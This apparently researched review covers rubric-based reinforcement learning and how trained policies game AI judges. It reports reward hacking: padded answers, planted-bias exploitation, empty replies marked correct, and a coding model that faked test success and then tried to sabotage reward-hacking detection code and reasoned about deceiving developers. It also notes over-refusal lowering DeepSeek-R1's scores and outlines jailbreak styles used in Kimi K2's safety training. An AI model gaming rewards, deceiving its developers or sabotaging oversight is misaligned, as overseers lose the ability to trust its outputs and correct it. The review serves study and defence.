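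The writer of a criterion receives a reward proportional to v × (1 − v), where v is the share of answers that meet the criterion. The reward is 0.25 if four of the eight answers meet it, 0.11 if one does, and zero if all do. It doesn't depend on whether meeting the criterion makes an answer better or worse. "Cites a source" and "cites no source" receive the same reward because they split the answers in the same way, and "begins with a vowel" receives 0.25 if half the answers do.

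To give the training a direction, the researchers use a public dataset that ranks seven answers to each prompt. They score these answers with the writer's criteria and reward the writer when the scores match the ranking. The writer never sees the answers, so it can't tailor its criteria to them.

Leaving out the rankings lowered the writer's average accuracy on six tests of judging from 58.1% to 56.9%, while leaving out the reward for splitting answers lowered it to 52.7%. The small drop without the rankings is weak evidence that a writer could do without any outside signal of which answer is better, because ties apparently count as errors in these tests and a reward for splitting answers removes ties directly. The untrained writer scored well below chance on some pairs, which suggests that ties were counted this way.

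The researchers then compared rewards for training Qwen3-8B. DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged the results, and GPT-4.1 also put DynamicRubric first.

| Policy and reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard 2 | WildBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 38.5 | 9.0 | 16.4 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, fixed rubrics from a 235-billion-parameter model | 58.5 | 15.7 | 25.2 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, DynamicRubric | 67.1 | 21.0 | 30.7 | 64.3 |
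| Qwen3-32B, no further training | 50.2 | 20.8 | 29.7 | 62.0 |

An eight-billion-parameter writer was a better source of reward than one almost 30 times its size that hadn't seen the answers. The resulting policy slightly outperformed a model four times its size. It also improved on mathematics, science and coding questions with known answers, which it hadn't trained on. Training took about three times as many processor-hours as training with a rule-based reward.

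WeChat now uses a model trained this way for the AI answers in its search service, which handles tens of millions of requests a day. The company reports, without giving figures, that people searched more and stayed longer than with the previous model. Both are measures of engagement, and people may also search more when the first answer didn't help.

### A reviser with a fixed core

*AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) revises the rubric without training the model that writes it. The policy is Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-OSS-120B scores its answers and writes a diagnosis of each one, noting signs of reward hacking and flaws in the criteria. GPT-5.1 summarises the diagnoses, searches a database of earlier summaries and revisions, and edits the rubric. It can add, delete, split, merge, reword or reweight criteria to close a loophole or raise the standard, or it can leave the rubric unchanged.

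GPT-5.1's instructions divide the rubric into an adaptive set and an anchor set. It may not rewrite the anchor criteria, which are meant to stop the policy drifting too far. This is a sensible precaution, since repeated revisions could gradually move the rubric away from its original purpose. But its benefit is unproven, because the ablations vary the memory, the models and the timing of the revisions, but not the anchor set.

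The policy's HealthBench score was 22.7 before training, 33.7 after training with the first rubric left unchanged, and 35.5 after training with a continually revised rubric. Wu and colleagues then trained a new policy from the start using the frozen final rubric from a full run, and it also scored 35.5. On GPQA-Diamond, the frozen final rubric gave 40.9% and continual revision gave 41.2%. Continual revision helped mainly by producing a better rubric, and adapting the rubric during training added very little.

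In a sample of the rubrics from science, medicine and instruction-following, the average number of safety criteria in the adaptive set fell from 4.0 in the first fifth of training to 2.2 in the last. The number of correctness criteria also fell, while the number of bonus criteria, such as giving helpful examples, rose from about one to more than six. Removing a criterion that every answer already meets is a sensible way to speed up learning, but it also removes the penalty if the policy later violates that criterion. An anchor set could prevent this, but only if it includes the safety criteria that matter.

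Papers from October 2026 focus on choosing what to change. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses feedback from the current policy to replace criteria that the policy already satisfies, mainly for writing video scripts. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) compares answers written with and without access to the rubric to show what the policy could do if reminded. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) divides updates between the policy and the rubric writer according to how informative the rewards are.

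### Whether this is AI improving AI

In AMARIS and DynamicRubric, models write the criteria, apply them, detect when the criteria stop working and replace them. The policy improves without a person reading any of its answers. In AMARIS, GPT-5.1 also decides what the policy should learn next. DynamicRubric is the stronger example because neither its rubric writer nor its judge is a frontier model. The writer and the policy both start as copies of Qwen3-8B, and after training the policy beats a larger model from the same family. DynamicRubric still depends partly on a stronger model, because GPT-4 produced the rankings that guide the rubric writer.

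The reply is that people still direct the training, since they chose the prompts, the overall goal, the reward formulas and the tests used to decide whether a run has succeeded. Outside signals also change the result, most clearly in EvoRubrics. With the physicians' rubrics, the policy improved on most tests, but without them it improved on one and declined on the rest.

That reply is right about direction, but it doesn't contradict the description, because a person can set the goal of a process that machines carry out. The reply also becomes weaker as models supply more of the outside signals. A model largely generated the dataset that supplies the given rubrics in *Think-with-Rubrics*, and DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the verdicts in EvoRubrics, so a signal from outside the loop doesn't necessarily come from a human. A rule against AI improving AI could therefore cover all of these systems or none,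 depending on its wording.

A better reason for restraint is that little of the process improves itself. *EvoRS* (2026) points out that methods with changing rubrics generally don't change the procedures for scoring answers and combining the scores. EvoRubrics and DynamicRubric use frozen judges to apply their criteria, and AMARIS's reviser doesn't become more capable. Only the self-rewarding loops use the improved model for all of the judging.

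### How far the loops have run

Published runs are short.

| System | What training changes | What comes from outside | Reported run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Rewarding Language Models | One model in both roles | Human-written examples at the start | Two rounds on its own judgements |
| Think-with-Rubrics, own rubrics only | The policy, which also writes the rubrics | Gemini's examples and a separate judge | Best after about 90 steps |
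| EvoRubrics, without references | Policy and rubric writer | DeepSeek's examples and verdicts | One pass through 4,000 prompts |
| DynamicRubric | Policy and rubric writer, in turn | Ranked answers and a frozen judge | Two rounds |
| AMARIS | The policy and the text of the rubric | Larger models that score and revise | Up to 400 steps |

*Think-with-Rubrics* gives the clearest stopping point. Its model performed best after 90 steps of 32 prompts each, which is about 2,900 prompts, or roughly a tenth of the 27,000 available. AMARIS ran for longer, but its rubric became more stable. In the first 80 steps, more than half of the revisions aimed to correct bad behaviour, while in the last 80, GPT-5.1 kept the rubric stable three-quarters of the time.

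In DynamicRubric, the policy was still improving when the experiment ended after two rounds. In the second round, the researchers trained one copy of the policy with the old rubric writer and another with a writer updated on the policy's new answers. The updated writer improved the policy on all four tests, with larger gains than the old one. This shows that updating the rubric writer helps, but two rounds are too few to tell whether the gains shrink with each round.

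## How trained models exploit their judges

Most published runs that train a policy and its rubrics together ended within a few hundred steps. Longer training gives a policy more time to exploit its judge's mistakes, because training reinforces whatever scores well, even when the score is undeserved. In an early example, Constitutional AI's over-trained models added the same comforting phrases to most of their answers.

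A rubric-based reward can fail because the judge credits an answer for a criterion it doesn't meet. For example, the judge might credit an answer for explaining why a dose is low when the answer only states the dose. Even if the judge applies every criterion correctly, the rubric may leave out something important, so a bloated or partly false answer can earn full marks. A more accurate judge should reduce undeserved credit on the listed criteria, but it can't penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't cover.

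### How much new credit is undeserved

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI measured the two failures separately. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, they trained one policy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping everything else the same. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policies' answers against the same rubrics, but they didn't use these grades in training.

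On the original model's answers, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of verdicts in both subjects. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and most of its errors were too lenient. In 19.8% of its science verdicts, it credited a criterion that the panel rejected, and in only 4.4% did it reject one that the panel credited. GRPO cancels leniency that benefits every answer equally, but a policy can learn which kinds of answer the judge treats more leniently.

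The researchers tested each policy on 300 held-out prompts every 25 training steps. Their main measure, the exploitation rate, covers only the criteria that the judge credits now but didn't credit at the previous check:

exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that all three panel models reject) / (weight of all new credits)

Suppose the judge newly credits four criteria with weights of 1.0, 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, and the whole panel rejects the last two. The exploitation rate is (0.7 + 0.3) / 3.0, or 33%. The measure is meant to be conservative, so a criterion doesn't count as exploited if even one panel model accepts it.

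| Subject | Weak judge, first check | Weak judge, end of training | Strong judge, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

Under the weak judge, most of what the policies gained late in training was undeserved. The undeserved share showed no upward trend under the strong judge. The problem isn't limited to small policies, because the share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points when policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters were trained on the medical prompts with the weak judge.

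The starting rates alone don't show that the policy has learned to exploit the judge. A criterion that has just changed from unmet to met is often a borderline case, so a judge will make more mistakes on new credits than on verdicts in general. The rate can also rise because real improvements run out, which leaves errors as a larger share of new credits. That seems to be part of what happened here. In medicine under the weak judge, the panel's average reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's own scores kept rising.

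The panel is also made up of AI judges. On about 3,200 verdicts from human experts in each subject, GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts slightly less closely than two of the panel models and slightly more closely than GPT-5.4. Some of the strong judge's apparent errors may therefore be the panel's mistakes. GPT-4o-mini matched the experts less closely than any of these models, which supports ranking it as the weaker judge.

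HealthBench gives a partly independent check, since the policies hadn't trained on its rubrics. The original model scored 21.4%. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 29.3% at step 200 and fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still at 31.6% at step 450. Even training on the exploited reward improved the model, but the policy trained with the strong judge scored almost four points higher by the end. The strong judge also costs much more to run, which is one reason developers still train with weak ones.

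### The mistakes that judges make

Across the four main runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which a judge gave undeserved credit. GPT-5.4 described why each mistake happened, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three types. The examples in this table are invented.

| Type of mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The answer meets only part of the criterion | 36.0% | The criterion requires the dose and the reason for caution, and the answer gives only the dose |
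| The judge fills in something the answer doesn't state | 34.6% | The answer recommends a scan, and the judge assumes it has said why the scan is urgent |
| The judge accepts something merely similar or on the same topic | 29.4% | The criterion names one drug interaction, and the answer discusses interactions in general |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both judges and barely changed between subjects or during training. The researchers conclude that these are general weaknesses of checking answers against rubrics, rather than blind spots of a particular model.

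In 32.9% of all cases, the criterion joined two requirements and the answer met only one. Splitting these criteria might prevent many of the mistakes, and the instructions to GPT-4.1 in *Chasing the Tail* already specify one fact per criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this in training. They did have the judges mark each medical criterion in a separate call, which changed the judges' agreement with experts by less than 1.5 points.

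Some judges make much cruder mistakes. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied judges that compare an answer with a known correct one, which should be easy. They noticed this mistake when a training run collapsed. The policy had stopped solving problems and was submitting very short replies without an answer, which the judge marked as correct. Many other judges, including leading commercial models, also gave credit to such replies, though some did so only rarely.

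Making the judge reason first, or taking a vote among several judgements, wasn't a reliable defence. Retraining the judge worked much better. Zhao and colleagues took the first sentence of each of 20,000 model-written solutions, labelled these sentences as wrong answers, and trained new judges on them together with 160,000 ordinary examples. The new judges almost never gave credit to empty replies, and they marked normal answers as well as before. Retraining suits mistakes that developers can describe and produce in bulk. It is harder to apply to a judge that treats implied points as stated, because the training examples would need correct verdicts on thousands of borderline cases.

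### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

If a policy gets worse after step 200, the developer can simply use the version from step 200. The difficulty is knowing when to stop, because the training judge's scores keep rising. Running a panel of frontier models at every check is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a signal that needs no judge at all. They call it the self-internalization gap, and compute it as follows:

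1. Give the current policy a prompt together with its rubric, and sample ten answers.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token of those answers when the policy can see the rubric.
3. Calculate it again for the same answers when the policy sees only the prompt.
4. Subtract the first average from the second, and average the result over 300 prompts.

The gap is normally negative because the policy generated the answers with the rubric in its prompt, so they are more probable with the rubric than without it. For example, if the average is −0.5 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, the gap is −0.7. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to follow the rubric without being shown it.

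The gap kept closing until the end of both strong-judge runs, but in both weak-judge runs it closed at first, then levelled off or widened partway through training. Within each run, the gap's correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97, and its best point came within 100 steps of the panel's. On the medical prompts, stopping at the gap's best point lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's reward (out of 100) across the three policy sizes, while choosing the version that the weak judge scored highest lost between 0.45 and 1.81 points. The improvement is modest, but measuring the gap takes little compute.

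In the same experiment, when the original model could read the medical rubric, the panel gave its answers 75% of the possible reward. Without seeing the rubric, no policy trained with the weak judge came close to that, and the best 7-billion-parameter version reached 38%. Part of the gap is trivial, since many criteria contain the fact that the answer should state. The gap still suggests that much of what rubric training teaches is which things to include.

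The gap measures how closely the policy's ordinary answers resemble those it writes when shown the rubric, so it can't detect faults that the rubric doesn't cover.

### Higher rubric scores for worse answers

To look for such faults, Mahmoud and colleagues gave 500 prompts to the original model and to the medical policy trained with the strong judge. The three panel models compared each pair of answers twice, once using the rubric and once without it. On the 432 prompts where both methods produced a winner, the panel preferred the trained policy 86% of the time when it used the rubric, and the original model 82% of the time when it didn't.

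Without the rubric, the panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer had grown from 2,086 characters to 5,778. It contained more claims, including more false ones.

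The researchers trace this to the contents of the rubrics. A language model sorted almost 13,000 criteria by what the judge had to check. Criteria that reward an answer for including something held 90.2% of the weight, and those that penalise errors or unwanted content held 8.6%. A rubric writer can easily list the facts an answer should contain, but can't list every way an answer might mislead or ramble. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of penalty criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

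Safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, improved more than any other category, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The policy had learned to add the warnings that the rubrics required, but the panel's rating for safety fell slightly.

The size of the disagreement depends partly on the instructions for judging without a rubric, which told the panel to count false claims and to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. This standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it favours the original model's shorter answers. No people compared the answers. The link between the rubrics' contents and the decline is a correlation, which the researchers suggest testing by reweighting the categories or adding criteria that target specific faults.

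A stronger judge helped here too, although it used the same rubrics. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one, and in science it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. But even in the best of the four runs, the trained policy won only 37.6% of the comparisons made without a rubric.

The pattern was weaker on HealthBench, where criteria against errors and unwanted content make up 22.5% of the weight. The policy's score rose from about 21% to 31%, but the panel preferred the original model's answers on 57% of the prompts with a clear result. A higher HealthBench score therefore doesn't prove that people would prefer the new answers, and the same applies to the other rubric-trained models that developers have evaluated with it.

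### Planting a bias in the judge

In an ordinary training run, researchers can't be sure which of a judge's biases the policy has found, or when it found it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by planting one known bias at a time. Their test environment, CHERRL, calculates

reward = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has the planted feature, 0 if it doesn't)

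The features were certain words, phrases that wish the reader well, praise for the answer itself, and a particular layout. A second judge checked for the feature, so the researchers could track the ordinary score and the bonus separately. They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias once on instruction-following prompts and once on HealthBench prompts, for a total of eight runs.

They placed the start of hacking at the step where the bonus had opened a clear gap between the two scores and the planted feature had become common among top-scoring answers. Because the exact step depends on what counts as clear and common, they tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most frequent result. In six runs, the policy found the bias:

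| Prompts | Planted bias | Start of hacking | Odds ratio before hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Good wishes | Step 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | Step 91 | 0.91 |
| Instruction-following | Certain words | Step 116 | 1.09 |
| Instruction-following | Layout | Step 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | Step 460 | 0.57 |
| Instruction-following | Self-praise | Step 478 | 0.53 |

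The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. Suppose 20% of good answers and 30% of poor ones contain self-praise. The odds are 0.25 and 0.43, so the ratio is 0.58. A ratio of 1 means the feature was equally common in both.

Policies were quicker to find features that were more common in good answers relative to poor ones. Wang and colleagues explain that training towards good answers also reinforces whatever accompanies them, so the feature appears more often and earns the bonus more often. When a feature appears mostly in poor answers, the ordinary score works against it, and the policy takes longer to learn that the bonus outweighs the loss. The features found quickest were barely more common in good answers than in poor ones, while self-praise, which was much rarer in good answers, took notably longer. The order was similar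 with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, but the evidence is six runs of one small model.

Once the policy had found a bias, it usually exploited it quickly. The share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps in every case except the layout, which spread slowly. When the researchers asked the untrained model directly for each feature, it produced the layout in 66% of attempts and the others in at least 95%. The layout apparently spread slowly because the small model was less able to produce it, which suggests that a more capable policy might exploit complicated biases faster.

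The policy did not hack the judge with good wishes on the instruction-following prompts or with the planted layout on HealthBench. The researchers suspect that it produced these features too rarely in those settings to receive the bonus often. Longer training might have led to hacking, so the two runs don't show that the judge was safe.

Self-praise did harm even though it was discovered late. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, and training without a planted bias raised this to 47.4. The score was 44.4 with the bias for certain words, 43.2 with the bias for good wishes, and 36.1 with the bias for self-praise, well below the untrained model. On Arena-Hard, a general chat test that another AI judge marks, several of the hacked policies lost little or nothing. Wang and colleagues suggest that this judge may be biased toward the same features. A second AI judge is therefore a useful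 check only if it doesn't share the first one's biases.

They also built an agent that searches the training records for hacking. It sees the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, proposes a possible shortcut, measures how common the shortcut is at different steps, and estimates when it began. The best version found the hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of when the hacking began were off by 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor, which read samples from 16 steps one at a time, missed three of the six. A single cheerful closing line looks innocent and becomes suspicious only when it starts to appear in most answers. Since every run in this comparison contained hacking, the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

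### Dropping criteria at random

Shortcuts work partly because the rubric stays the same. If "well organised" earns points at every training step and for many prompts, a policy that opens each answer with a neat list will collect those points every time. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make such habits less rewarding by removing a random share of the criteria at each training step. At least three criteria remain, and the score is their usual weighted average. The method uses the same remaining criteria for all answers to a prompt, because GRPO compares those answers' scores with one another. It needs no extra calls to the judge.

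Dropout makes an answer's lead over its group vary more, especially when the lead depends on a single criterion. The average lead stays the same, apart from a scale factor that GRPO removes. Suppose one answer leads by one point on a single criterion, and another leads by 0.1 points on each of ten criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, the variance of the lead is 0.25 for the first answer and 0.025 for the second. Learning from the first is therefore noisier, which should slow the spread of shortcuts that satisfy only one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have proved that it explains their results.

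One study trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both this judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked the models' answers to new prompts. The medical test was the hardest part of HealthBench, and the science test was ResearchQA, a set of questions about research. Without dropout, Claude's score for the largest medical model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising and reached 72%.

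The table gives the stronger judge's scores. The peak is the best score without dropout, and the other columns are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy size and test | Peak, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropped | Late, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, HealthBench | 31.2% | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| 8 billion, ResearchQA | 67.5% | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| 4 billion, HealthBench | 27.9% | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
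| 4 billion, ResearchQA | 63.2% | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| 1.7 billion, HealthBench | 19.8% | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| 1.7 billion, ResearchQA | 50.3% | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

Dropout raised most of the late scores, by up to seven points on ResearchQA, but it only slowed the decline. By step 600, the largest ResearchQA policy had lost 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 with half the criteria dropped. Stopping at the peak would have been far better, but that requires a reliable way to recognise it. The stronger judge costs about 20 times as much as the training judge, though a developer would need it only for occasional checks. Dropout is most useful as cheap protection for a developer who might train for too long.

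The smaller gains may be partly luck. Yang and colleagues repeated only one setting, the four-billion-parameter medical policy with half the criteria dropped. One run scored 26.2% and the other 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout. The three-point gain in the table comes from the better run. The results for the largest policy on ResearchQA are more convincing because both dropout rates raised the score by more than six points.

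Too much dropout also lowers performance. With 60% of the criteria removed, the largest medical policy averaged 27.7%, slightly worse than with none removed. An alternative method, which gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the current answers, did worse, at 27.0%. The researchers suspect that it concentrates the reward on the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit.

Ordinary dropout works poorly when several criteria in a rubric state the same requirement. For example, one medical question in the training data asks at what age children commonly suffer a particular elbow injury, and several criteria in its rubric concern the same age range. If three criteria restate one requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping criteria with similar wording and dropping each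 group together. This added between 0.8 and 2.8 points to the late scores. However, the largest gain came from the setting they ran twice, and it falls to less than one point when both runs of each method are averaged.

Both judges in these tests marked answers against rubrics, so the results concern undeserved credit and don't show whether dropout helps with faults the rubrics omit. Catching those faults requires better rubrics. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs rubric loopholes before training starts, and a developer could combine it with dropout or any other remedy used during training.

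### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

The exploits described so far lowered the quality of answers. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a more worrying effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in coding environments they knew were vulnerable. One cheat was to make a program exit early with a signal that the test software treats as success.

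As the model learned to cheat, it also began to reason about deceiving its developers and to cooperate with people who had harmful aims. When the researchers had it work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, even though the model still cheated.

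The model earned its reward by fooling programs that run tests, not AI judges, which are usually considered easier to exploit. The study therefore shows that reward hacking can lead to worse behaviour, but not that exploiting an AI judge has this effect. The result with the changed instructions suggests that it matters whether the model has reason to see its behaviour as cheating. A policy that pads its medical answers to satisfy a rubric may have no such reason, whereas one that falsely claims to have followed its instructions is closer to the model whose code faked its test results.

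## How developers combine safety and capability grading in released models

Most of the experiments described so far trained a small model on one or two kinds of reward. Developers of released models have to combine many kinds, because the same model must solve equations, write well and refuse to help with crimes. Their technical reports usually describe which kind of judge grades which tasks, but rarely include the judge's full instructions or measurements of what each reward contributed.

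### Safety among Kimi K2's checkable tasks

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K2 in July 2025 as an open model with about a trillion parameters. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report by its Kimi Team, describes reinforcement learning with two main sources of reward. One is performance on a large collection of tasks that the team calls verifiable, and the other is the model's own judgement of its answers to all other tasks.

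The verifiable collection uses language model judges as well as fixed checks. Software tests check code, and programs check whether answers follow instructions about length and format. A language model judges whether answers follow instructions that a program can't interpret, and a further check looks for answers that falsely claim to have followed the instructions. Another judge checks each sentence of an answer for factual claims that the supplied material doesn't support.

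The team also lists its safety tasks here. People wrote starting prompts about common risks such as violence, fraud and discrimination, and three models then took over:

1. An attacking model turns the prompts into jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request as fiction, role-play or academic discussion.
2. A target model responds.
3. A judge reads the exchange and uses a rubric for that task to decide whether the attack succeeded.

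Although the verdict is a yes or no, like the result of a software test, it is a language model's opinion of a free-form answer, so the judge can make the same mistakes as any other AI judge. The team doesn't publish these rubrics or explain how the verdict contributes to the reward.

At an earlier stage, Kimi K2's developers had also used an AI judge with rubrics to train capability. They generated simulated tasks, each with its own rubric, to teach the model to use software tools. The judge discarded attempts that didn't meet the rubric, and the model learned to imitate the rest.

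### Kimi K2 as its own critic

For creative writing, open questions and other tasks without a checkable answer, Kimi K2 writes several answers, compares them in pairs and ranks them. The team first trained it to judge on a mixture of public and in-house preference data. The critic's instructions come from three sets of rubrics:

| Rubrics | What they cover |
|---|---|
| Core | Clarity and relevance, natural and engaging conversation, and an objective tone without flattery |
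| Prescriptive | No compliments at the start of an answer, and no passages explaining why the answer is good |
| Human-written | Criteria from the company's data team for particular kinds of instruction |

The team added the prescriptive rules to prevent reward hacking. The ban on self-justification targets the same habit as the self-praise that Wang and colleagues planted as a bias in CHERRL.

*Kimi K2* lists helpfulness, creativity, depth of reasoning, factuality and safety as the aims of this system. However, the core and prescriptive rubrics contain no criterion about harm, and none that directs the critic to check facts. The human-written rubrics, which the team doesn't publish, may cover safety. The critic can also weigh even mandatory rubrics against its own "internal priors", so it might prefer a safer answer even if no rubric requires it. This is unreliable, since the models tested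 on RubricBench often failed to generate a criterion requiring refusal.

The published rubrics may make the model less safe in one way. The team acknowledges that the rubrics favour confident answers and penalise remarks such as "this may not be accurate", so the model may sometimes overstate its certainty. If a parent asks about a child's fever, a confident wrong answer could be more dangerous than a hesitant one.

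The rewards then update the policy. Training tries to make this quantity as small as possible, on average:

(r − r̄ − τ × log(π(answer) / π_old(answer)))²

Here r is the answer's reward, r̄ is the average reward for its group, and π and π_old are the answer's probabilities under the new and previous versions of the policy. The square is zero when the answer's probability has changed by a factor of exp((r − r̄) / τ). If τ is 0.5, an answer that scores 0.5 above its group's average should become about 2.7 times as likely. As in GRPO, only the difference from the group's average reward matters. The report doesn't explain how the critic's ranking is converted into r.

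The team also sets a maximum length for each type of task and penalises answers that exceed it. This limits padding, one of the easiest ways to exploit a judge.

### Whether checkable tasks improve the critic

Kimi K2 keeps training its critic during reinforcement learning, using the policy's latest answers to prompts with verifiable rewards. The report gives no formula for this update. A simple version would show the critic a right and a wrong solution to the same problem and reward it for preferring the right one. The team expects what the critic learns from these tasks to improve its judgement on tasks with no right answer, such as writing a story.

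These updates would give a self-judging model an outside check on its misconceptions. But *Kimi K2* doesn't compare a critic that received them with one that didn't, so its claim that the method improved creative writing and the understanding of users' intentions rests on the results of the whole training process.

Two experiments also give some reason to doubt that better judgement on other tasks carries over to safety. DeepSeek-GRM judged harm well but code poorly, and reinforcement learning on instruction-following made the rubrics in *Think-with-Rubrics* worse at judging safety. Neither experiment tested Kimi K2's method, but both make it risky to assume that training a judge on mathematics makes it better at judging harm.

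The finished model did well on open-ended tasks. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, which an AI judge grades, it won 85.0% of comparisons, compared with 68.5% for Claude Opus 4 and 59.3% for an updated version of DeepSeek-V3. Human users also rated it highly, ranking it fifth overall on a public leaderboard based on more than 3,000 votes. The self-critique may explain these results, but so may better data or a better starting model.

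To test safety, the team attacked Kimi K2 and three other open models with prompts generated by Promptfoo, an automated testing tool, and had people review the results. The table gives the percentage of tests passed under iterative jailbreaks, in which an attacker keeps revising its prompt. The last row is the simple average of the other rows.

| Type of request | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B |
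|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 92.2 | 66.7 | 72.6 | 74.5 |
| Crime | 57.6 | 21.2 | 25.8 | 53.0 |
| Misinformation | 64.0 | 54.0 | 84.1 | 69.8 |
| Privacy | 76.7 | 100 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| Security | 43.9 | 61.0 | 43.9 | 78.0 |
| Average | 66.9 | 60.6 | 63.9 | 74.4 |

Kimi K2 was the best of the four models on harmful content and crime, the areas closest to the starting prompts for its safety training, and the worst on privacy. This suggests the training protected it mainly against the kinds of harm it was trained on, but the evidence is limited because the privacy result comes from at most 30 prompts per model. Kimi K2's lead also disappeared under some other attacks. When the attacker worked up to a harmful request over several turns, Kimi K2 passed 64.7% of the harmful-content tests, compared with 86.3% for Qwen3. The team didn't report how Kimi K2 performed before its safety training.

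### DeepSeek, from self-voting to a policy that is also the judge

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using "the constitutional AI approach" for general tasks, with DeepSeek-V3's own votes as the feedback. DeepSeek thus applied the name to more than harmlessness training, and it reports that the method led to much better performance in "subjective evaluations".

The statement takes up one paragraph. DeepSeek doesn't reproduce a constitution there, and it gives no figures for training with and without the votes. It does report how well the model judges pairs of answers on RewardBench:

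| Judge | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, one judgement | 79.8% | 87.0% | 84.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, six votes | 82.6% | 89.5% | 89.2% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 76.1% | 88.1% | 86.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | 79.7% | 91.1% | 87.6% |

With six votes, the same judge was about equally accurate on safety and reasoning. This gave DeepSeek little reason to build a separate judge for harm, though it doesn't show that the judge was an equally good source of reward for both.

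In its next major model, DeepSeek used one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The researchers trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers, which they produced by prompting DeepSeek-V3, and the safety model on 106,000 prompts. They graded reasoning tasks with fixed rules. Unlike in Constitutional AI, a model's judgements trained the reward for helpfulness.

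The last stage of training, which used all of these rewards together, raised R1's score from 75.6% to 92.3% on Arena-Hard and from 62.1% to 87.6% on AlpacaEval 2, both of which an AI judge grades. Scores on mathematics, science and code rose by less than two points on most tests, partly because the model had already had extensive training on reasoning. The learned rewards therefore seem to have changed how R1 answered much more than its ability to solve problems.

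The safety reward also hurt R1's performance on a test of factual questions in Chinese, where its score fell from 66.9% to 63.7% in the last stage. In the first version of the report, the researchers wrote that R1 did poorly on this test because it refused some questions after safety training, and that it could have scored above 70% otherwise. Refusing a question lowers a model's score on such a test even if it could have answered correctly.

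Guo and colleagues rated the safety of R1 on its own as moderate, comparable to that of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. They rated it as safer when a separate risk-control system filtered its use. Because they were wary of reward hacking, they ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps on tasks without a reliable reward.

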